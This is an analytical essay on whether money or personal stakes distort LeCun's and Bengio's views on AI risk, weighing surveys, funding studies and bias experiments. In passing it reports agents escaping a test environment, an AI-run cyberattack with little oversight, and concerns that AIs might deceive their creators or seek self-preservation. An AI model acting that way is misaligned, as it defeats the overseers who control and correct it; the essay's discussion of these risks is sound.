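Tegmark's remark about corporate lobbying comes close to saying that LeCun spoke for Meta, but it is poorly supported. Tegmark gave no example of LeCun changing a view to help Meta's lobbyists. His list of people with serious arguments about extinction included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, whose companies also had lobbyists. Tegmark's institute also campaigns on the dangers of AI. Marcus's charge about dates is more specific, but it concerns LeCun's doubts about LLMs, not his view of risk.

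In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio wrote that arguments for speeding up AI often come from very rich people and corporate lobbies with "a vested financial interest", and that opponents of regulation often have a financial or personal interest in the race. This general accusation could cover LeCun, but the essay mentions him only as a friend with whom Bengio had debated.

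For evidence, Bengio pointed to fossil-fuel companies and to thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, as past cases where companies profited while other people were harmed. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $1 billion and cause an expected $3 billion of harm, and that the company would have to pay for only $100 million of it. The company gains $900 million by releasing the model, and everyone else loses $2.9 billion. This doesn't require anyone at the company to deceive himself, so the argument supports regulation even if every executive is honest. But it does little to explain why a particular scientist on the payroll thinks that the expected harm is small.

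LeCun has always given another reason for supporting open release. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". This view suited Meta, but LeCun seems to have partly influenced the company's position. Fast Company Middle East describes Meta's decision to release Llama 2 as an about-face that LeCun welcomed. Billy Perrigo, who interviewed LeCun for TIME, wrote that Meta had committed itself to openness under his "spiritual leadership".

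Later events are better evidence than either description. By June 2026 Meta had "clammed up", as French Tech Journal puts it, and Chinese companies led in open models. LeCun was still arguing for openness and promoting Project Tapestry, a plan to build an open model that many AI assistants could use. If he had only been repeating Meta's strategy, we would expect him to have lost interest in openness when Meta did.

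In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander rejects the theory that companies warn about AI to advertise their products, distract from present harms or capture regulators. One of his main arguments is that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also notes, in brackets, that LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company" and isn't worried.

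LeCun was already dismissing the danger in 2019, so he passes Alexander's own test. That counts against the implication that the company explains the lack of worry.

### From regulatory capture to effective altruism

LeCun has continued to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. In November 2025, when he was about to leave Meta, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. LeCun said that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into restricting open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". At VivaTech the following June, French Tech Journal reports, LeCun said companies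 like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", and compared anyone who would block the technology to those who resisted the printing press.

In October 2026 LeCun alleged a different motive. He told Forlini that many people who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and explained that he meant effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its causes include global health, animal welfare and the risks of AI. LeCun called the movement "super toxic" and said that paranoia led its followers in AI labs to make poor decisions.

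LeCun targeted Amodei by name and cited personal connections as evidence. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. LeCun said that Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy but is "totally into it". Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says that its employees hold a wide range of views. Forlini adds that Amodei and many of the company's founding staff are known to sympathise with the movement's ideas and have attended its events.

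The connections make it plausible that effective altruism influenced Amodei. They don't show that he weighs the evidence badly, since people can pick up a true belief from their relatives. An "agenda" of this kind also differs from a financial interest. LeCun was describing people who believe in a danger too strongly, whereas in 2023 he had described companies that exploit fear for profit.

These two accusations fit together awkwardly. LeCun told Forlini that when Amodei and Altman say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, the warnings hurt their companies, which is a reason to think the two men mean them. LeCun could answer that the warnings drive away customers but win over regulators. He would then need evidence that Anthropic expects to gain more from regulators than it loses in sales.

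Alexander offers good evidence of Amodei's sincerity in a 62-page record, dated 27 October 2013, of a debate about strategy on AI risk. Amodei had no job in the technology industry then, and Anthropic didn't exist, so he can't have invented the danger to help the company. But the record doesn't count against LeCun's newer charge, and may slightly support it, because Amodei was debating with Eliezer Yudkowsky and other people who were already worried about AI. Alexander also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is better explained by conviction than by a corporate plot, though LeCun would presumably call that conviction paranoia.

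LeCun also said that "apparently people are having mental issues". Forlini mentions a Financial Times report that staff at several AI companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress over the harm their work might do. Their distress doesn't make their forecasts right, but it suggests that they believe the danger is real and didn't make it up for regulators.

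LeCun's description does not fit the whole field. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that some people expect effective altruism to fade away now that AI safety has become a movement of its own. LeCun's charge could still apply to Bengio because of his grants from Open Philanthropy, but Bengio took them for years without becoming alarmed about AI.

### Accusations against Bengio

Serious accusations that Bengio profits from alarm are harder to find. Business Insider included him in its own list of people who had spread the idea that AI could cause extinction, but Ng hadn't named anyone. Ng's theory was about large companies that feared open-source competitors. LeCun thought Bengio was helping such companies by accident.

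The journalist Alex Reisner instead criticized Bengio's priorities after hearing him speak. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, Bengio worried that future AIs might deceive their creators and that people might use powerful systems to influence public opinion. He estimated that the catastrophic harms were three to 20 years away. Reisner objected that Bengio didn't mention how fake videos were already affecting public debate, or meaningfully address the harm chatbots were doing to people's mental health. Even if Reisner is right, Bengio need not have gained anything from those priorities.

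Bengio had answered the general form of this complaint in 2024, after people asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would take attention from existing harms. He replied that nobody asks for silence about climate change in order to protect discussion of child labour, and that people with either concern about AI want governments to regulate it. This is only a partial answer, since a newspaper or parliamentary committee has limited time and a talk about extinction can easily use up all of it, but it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the two concerns require opposing policies.

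A critic could argue from LawZero's grants that Bengio has a financial motive, but that argument would differ from Ng's, LeCun's and Reisner's, and it would apply only to what Bengio has said since he began planning LawZero.

### Bengio's account of his own bias

Bengio has accused himself of motivated reasoning in more detail than any of the other critics has. He did so in his October 2026 letter and earlier in August 2023, almost two years before LawZero's launch, when he explained in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* why he had taken so long to worry.

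Bengio read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood its argument about losing control of AI but hadn't "fully digested" what it meant for his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would enjoy large benefits long before then. So he carried on with his research and felt good about it, "somehow looking the other way".

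When ChatGPT came out, Bengio immediately looked for its failures and found some. A motivated reasoner might respond this way to an unwelcome result, but any good scientist would also test a surprising new system. Within a month or two he was impressed. He then estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

Bengio attributes his earlier attitude to the wish to think well of oneself, without mentioning money. He had built his career on the idea that his research was good for humanity, and found it painful to think this research might be "greatly destructive". He wrote that people in that position tend to brush the thought aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments.

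Bengio says that his attachment to his work made him ignore the danger, whereas a critic of LawZero would allege the opposite bias, that his interests make him exaggerate it. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, another essay from that year, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He may well have meant it, but anyone who brings bad news can say the same.

Bengio's account fits his interviews from 2016 to 2019, in which he took the long-term danger seriously but put it far in the future. However, he gave this account after changing his mind, and it makes his new position look a little better. By attributing his old view to bias and his new one to evidence, he assumes that the new view is correct. Someone who thinks he was right in 2019 would see no need to explain his earlier view by bias.

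Bengio's alarm may not show simply that he stopped fooling himself. One reason he gives for his shorter forecast is that he had spent over two years on a training method that might supply the reasoning LLMs lacked. If the method could do that, human-level AI was closer than he had thought. His alarm therefore depended partly on a high opinion of his own research, and pride in that research could have alarmed him as easily as reassured him.

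In his April 2025 talk, Bengio said that he had known the arguments for years but took them seriously only when he thought about his children and grandchild, and that love made him change direction. Such love can make someone face a danger he has been avoiding, but it can also make a small probability feel much larger than it is. Bengio can't tell which of these happened just by examining his feelings, so finding out requires evaluating the arguments about agents.

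Bengio wrote in 2023 that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his thinking, and he asked people with strong views on both sides, himself included, to examine what lay behind their certainty. His 2024 essay is less even-handed. It discusses the financial interests of people who oppose regulation but contains almost nothing about the interests of people who support it. He does admit there that, after a career of publishing openly, he finds it painful to ask whether freely shared knowledge is always good.

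### Why accusations of motive are cheap

It is easy to find a motive for almost anyone in this argument, and often two motives that point in opposite directions.

| Person | A motive to sound the alarm | A motive to reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Strict rules might burden Anthropic's smaller competitors | Anthropic sells the kind of system he warns about |
| Hinton | Warnings from an inventor of the technology attract attention | Deep learning is his life's work |
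| Bengio | Donors and governments pay LawZero to reduce the danger | Deep learning is his life's work too |
| LeCun | Fear of LLM agents could send customers to AMI Labs | A slowdown could hold AMI Labs back |

An accuser can say that Amodei warns about AI because he wants regulation, but if Amodei stopped, the same accuser could say he wanted sales. Since an accuser could find a motive either way, the accusation can't help explain why Amodei gives the warnings.

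The same point follows from the likelihood ratio. Suppose 95% of prominent people whose interests distort their judgement have a stake in the argument, and so do 95% of those whose interests don't. The ratio for LeCun or Bengio having a stake is then 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, so learning that he has one doesn't change the odds that his interests distort his judgement.

An accusation is more useful if evidence could disprove it. Marcus gives an example in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, from another quarrel on X in November 2023. Cédric O, a former French minister, had joined in to comment on regulation while working for Mistral, a French company that builds LLMs. Marcus wrote that O had "arguably" reversed his position, which anyone can check against what O said in office. Even a clear reversal would leave some doubt about his motives, though, because a minister speaks for his government,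 and O may have privately disagreed with its policy all along.

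## Surveys, funding studies and experiments on interested experts

People who accuse LeCun or Bengio of bias are mostly guessing about why he holds his views. Researchers can instead measure how many people share his view but not his stake in it, and how much a stake usually sways experts. If most researchers who gain nothing from AMI Labs also doubt that scaling will produce human-level intelligence, LeCun's stake is hardly needed to explain his doubts.

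### The AAAI survey

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field by 24 experienced researchers. It came with a survey of 475 people, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, about 67% of respondents were academics, 19% worked for companies, and 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

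The question was about current approaches in general, not only the language models in The Decoder's headline. Anyone who thinks scaling all of today's methods will fail must also think scaling LLMs will fail, so the survey supports LeCun on that point. But "unlikely" is much milder than "dead end", and a researcher who expects LLMs to reach human level after one more good idea could also have answered "unlikely".

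The 76% may not describe all 475 people, because respondents chose which chapters of the report to answer questions on. According to AAAI (2025), only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI (machines that learn by acting in the physical world), and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the question about scaling, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 170 people, who probably chose the topic because they cared about it.

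The doubt can't have come mainly from people at companies with something to sell. If respondents had the same mix of employers as the whole sample, non-academics could account for at most 33 of the 76 percentage points, even if every one of them doubted scaling. The other 43 would have to come from academics, so at least 64% of academics (43 ÷ 67) would have shared the doubt.

University researchers aren't neutral, even though they don own large stakes in AMI Labs. AAAI points out that the scale and cost of the leading models keep universities from developing them, and asks whether scale might come to matter less. A professor who can't afford to compete with OpenAI would presumably hope that it does.

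By a rough estimate, the survey makes LeCun's doubt about scaling only weak evidence that an interest distorted his view. Suppose that such an interest would have made him certain to doubt scaling, and that without one he would have had the same 76% chance of doubting it as other researchers. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.3, so his doubt would raise the probability that an interest produced it from 50% to only about 57%. The survey does much less to dispel suspicion of his stronger claim, that LLMs are a dead end. If only one disinterested researcher in five would go that far, the ratio could be as high as 5, and the probability would rise from 50% to 83%.

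The survey is also old for the field, since the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. By late November 2026, AI could complete much longer tasks, and a mathematician at Anthropic had used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson reported. Many respondents may have changed their minds since the survey. Many experts shared LeCun's view in early 2025, but fewer may have shared it when he repeated it in Seoul in October 2026.

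### Agreement without a stake

According to AAAI's chapter on embodied AI, text leaves out the mundane knowledge that people take for granted, and a machine can get that knowledge only by interacting with the world. This is very close to LeCun's argument. Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, who chaired the chapter, was publishing on robots in 1993, long before anyone could invest in a world-model company. Of those who answered the chapter's questions, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, though people interested in robots were the most likely to answer.

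The same chapter is less supportive of LeCun's remedy. LeCun has put great weight on learning from video, but the chapter argues that passively watching video won't teach a machine how to act either. JEPA systems can also learn from actions, as the small model he co-authored does, so the disagreement may be one of emphasis. Still, someone can share his objection to text without sharing his confidence in JEPA, which is what AMI Labs sells.

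Such agreement makes a financial explanation less necessary, but the view could still be mistaken. LeCun's claim that no text could teach a model about objects on moving tables had proved wrong by 2023, yet two years later the chapter still included the statement that common sense can come only from interaction. People with nothing to gain can share a false assumption, especially if they learned it from the same papers.

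The survey is much less useful for judging Bengio. In the chapter on ethics and safety, 75% of respondents chose misinformation as a pressing concern, 59% privacy and 49% responsibility. AAAI's summary gives no figure for losing control of AI. Van der Weij also reports that 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Bengio would share that preference, but so would someone who worries only about privacy.

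The chapter contains Bengio's argument about self-preservation. Bengio took much of his warning from Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the chapter. Their agreement shows that a scientist can hold this view without running LawZero, but it doesn't independently confirm the view.

Bengio's optimism about Scientist AI has less support of this kind, since by his own account few people who work on catastrophic risk share it. A better survey would have separate questions about the danger and the remedy, and would break down the answers by employer. It would also cover the same people before and after a major result, to show whether employees of AI companies changed their minds more slowly than academics.

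### Tobacco money and passive smoking

Medical researchers have measured how experts' conclusions vary with their financial interests. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors graded each review's quality without knowing who wrote it or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they had received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

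Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, these 29 were 94% of the reviews by affiliated authors, which implies a total of 31. Other authors wrote the remaining 75 reviews, and only 10 of those (13%) found no harm.

The odds of a "not harmful" verdict were therefore 29 to 2 among affiliated authors and 10 to 65 among the rest, an odds ratio of about 94. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero put it at 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide because so few affiliated authors dissented, but even its lower end is a very large effect. None of the other factors predicted the conclusion, so a reader couldn't have identified the industry's reviews by their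 quality. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded the work.

This is strong evidence that readers should check affiliations, but much weaker evidence that money changed anyone's mind. The European Environment Agency describes an industry that funded and published research supporting its position and suppressed research that didn't. A company that finds scientists who already agree with it and pays them to write will get almost the same 94% without changing anyone's opinion. AMI Labs' investors and LawZero's donors may also have chosen to back LeCun and Bengio because they already liked their views.

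Showing that a funder influenced a particular person requires following that person's work over time. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* does this for a single review paid for by the tobacco industry. Equivalent evidence about LeCun might be an early draft in which he acknowledges a serious problem with JEPA and a published version that omits the problem after an investor has read the draft.

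### Drug trials and company-funded AI research

The effect of sponsorship is much smaller in drug research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

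Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

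The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of method and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83). Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that Lisa Bero, the senior author, lists several ways a sponsor can tilt a study, including framing the question, choosing the design, reporting selectively and putting a "spin" on the conclusions. For instance, a company can compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, run the trial perfectly and truthfully report that its own drug did better.

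The closest parallel is what LeCun and Bengio publish about their own systems. AMI Labs can choose the tasks on which it tests JEPA, and LawZero can choose which kinds of harm its theorem covers. A reader who checks only the mathematics or the code could miss the effect of those choices. There is a similar gap between results and conclusions in Bengio's work, where his stated confidence in Scientist AI goes well beyond what his safety case supports.

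*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of bacteria and fibres added to infant formula, and finds no significant link between funding and conclusions. Of the 40 industry trials, 32 (80%) had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 trials with other declared funding (64%). The ratio of these percentages is 1.26, close to Cochrane's 1.34, and 11 trials are too few to rule out an effect of that size.

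The degree of company involvement may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those they funded with others. LawZero's mix of government and foundation funders might therefore protect it a little, but only if some of them would be content to learn that Scientist AI doesn't work.

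*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examines industry-funded papers, including which subfields they concentrate on. It reports that these papers are a growing share of the field and that their citation impact is growing too. They are also more insular in what they cite than other papers, and they cite more recent work.

Those patterns could make a field overconfident in one method. If companies pay mostly for work on LLMs, and the resulting papers mostly cite each other, students will meet few alternatives and may conclude that none work. LeCun's complaint that Silicon Valley is hypnotised by LLMs would then be partly justified. But companies may also fund the laboratories that were already the most productive, which would raise citations without influencing anyone's opinion.

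These measure attention, not conclusions, so they can't show whether a company's money makes a researcher more favourable to its models. Barnes and Bero's method would suit that question. Assessors could classify several hundred papers, without knowing who wrote them, by whether they conclude that LLMs reason, or that agents are controllable, and then compare the results by employer and funder.

### The motorcycle case

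It is hard to separate shaping from selection in funding studies because experts choose their employers and funders choose their experts. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning interests at random. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). The economist David Autor describes the procedure in lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006).

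Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Each knew that the other had the same information and that a judge had already decided the case from the same material. Before negotiating, each wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus.

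They then had 30 minutes to settle. The driver's side started with $10, and each dollar stood for $10,000 in the lawsuit. Every five minutes both sides submitted bids. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint; otherwise, each side paid legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied. Failing to settle was expensive for both sides, so two people with the same information had good reason to agree quickly.

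Babcock and her co-authors varied when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they read the testimony. The others first read the testimony, guessed the award and judged what was fair. Both groups had the same stake in the outcome by the time they negotiated, but only the first had it while reading.

In the 1995 experiment, participants who learned their side before reading the case judged it more in their own favour, and settled less often, than those who learned it afterwards. Earlier experiments had found only that people with self-serving estimates were less likely to settle, and stubbornness might have caused both the estimates and the failure to settle. Stubbornness can't easily explain the 1995 result, because stubborn people were equally likely to end up in either group. The design was based on the idea that people find it easier to read new information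 in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

The effect of timing may be small, however. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. People who knew their side first again settled less often, but the difference was substantially smaller, and the Bayesian analysis even assigned most of the credibility to no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous. The direction of the original result is plausible, but its size deserves little weight.

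### A view formed before the interest

LeCun doubted LLMs before AMI Labs existed, and Bengio argued against agents before LawZero existed. On those questions they resemble the participants who read the testimony before learning which side they were on. Their original conclusions are therefore less open to bias from those organisations, but older interests, such as LeCun's research on video or Bengio's on probabilistic reasoning, could still have influenced them.

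The comparison fails once new evidence arrives. People in the motorcycle case had nothing more to read after they learned their side, whereas LeCun and Bengio have had to interpret new results while leading their organisations. LeCun already led AMI Labs when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, and Bengio already led LawZero when newer models began to behave better in tests.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, describes a situation closer to theirs. A classroom exercise randomly assigned 391 law students to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as judge in an insider-trading case. More than half of the government's advocates then predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's advocates, with the judges in between.

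Most of these students had studied the general law on insider trading before they learned their side, and at most 40 minutes passed between the assignment and the prediction. This earlier, neutral study didn't protect them when they judged a particular case. The gap was wider in these classes than in one where students had known their side for five days, although the instructor hadn't randomised the timing. An old opinion about LLMs in general may protect LeCun just as little when he judges a new result.

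This kind of bias can also outlast the role. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, had people act as prosecutors or defence lawyers and afterwards asked them to predict the court's ruling. Their predictions still favoured the side they had represented, even when they expected a substantial payment for accuracy.

That weakens one argument in LeCun's favour, which is that he kept defending open models after leaving Meta. He might have come to believe sincerely in openness during his twelve years at a company that benefited from it, and kept that belief after he left. This is less likely to explain his doubts about LLMs, because Meta had little reason to encourage them.

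### Professionals, and what reduces the bias

Results from students playing for a few dollars may not apply to eminent scientists. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half had to imagine that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had.

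The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Experience made no difference. The effect appeared even though nobody's pay depended on the answer and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which nearly revealed the study's purpose. The effect was fairly modest, since the company's auditors still rejected its accounts in most cases.

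In further experiments, Moore and colleagues had people advise the buyer or seller of a company and then privately estimate its value. They paid the advisers for coming close to the judgement of impartial experts. These private estimates were also biased, so the advisers apparently believed what they had said in public, as motivated reasoners do.

Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to reduce it much. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that telling people about it had no effect in their earlier work. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Much of the argument about AI fits this description. Bengio is unusual in accusing himself of bias, but admitting it doesn't show that he has corrected for it.

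A more specific exercise, listing the weaknesses in one's own case, did work. Babcock and colleagues gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to do this before negotiating. Only 4% of the pairs who did this failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award fell from $21,783 to $4,676.

LawZero came close to doing this exercise when it listed the assumptions and exclusions in its safety case. LeCun has allowed that JEPA may face an obstacle nobody has seen yet, but without naming a weakness. He would do better to write down which results on which tasks would persuade him that world models were failing or that LLMs were succeeding. Bengio could do the same for the behaviour of agents.

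### From group averages to two people

A group average can supply a starting estimate of how likely it is that an interest produced a particular person's verdict. If the interested and disinterested groups are otherwise alike, and the interest never pushes anyone the other way, the share of favourable verdicts that it accounts for is

(rate with the interest − rate without it) ÷ rate with the interest

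For the auditors, this is (29 − 21) ÷ 29, or 28%. Most of the approvals would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell from the totals which ones.

| Setting | With the interest | Without it | Share the interest could account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not harmful" verdicts on passive smoking (Barnes and Bero) | 94% | 13% | 86% |
| Approvals by auditors (Moore and colleagues) | 29% | 21% | 28% |
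| Favourable conclusions about drugs and devices (Cochrane) | 1.34 times the rate without it | | 25% |

The tobacco figure is the least trustworthy measure of how much an interest shapes an expert's judgment, because the industry could choose its authors. The auditors' figure avoids that problem because the experimenters decided who worked for whom, but a hypothetical client is a much weaker interest than a company or a life's work. It isn't obvious which of these groups LeCun and Bengio belong with, and the choice makes a big difference.

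Evidence about the individual can then change the starting estimate. If a critic stated his view before the stake existed, an illustrative ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of selection would lower the chance of shaping from the auditors' 28% to about 9%, or from the tobacco reviews' 86% to about 60%. The lower starting point is easier to defend for LeCun's basic doubt about LLMs, because so many researchers without his stake shared that doubt in 2025. LeCun's promise that JEPA will work and Bengio's promise that Scientist AI will work are closer to sponsored research on a company's own product, because each man's organisation is building the system he promotes. Fewer disinterested people also agree with these promises.
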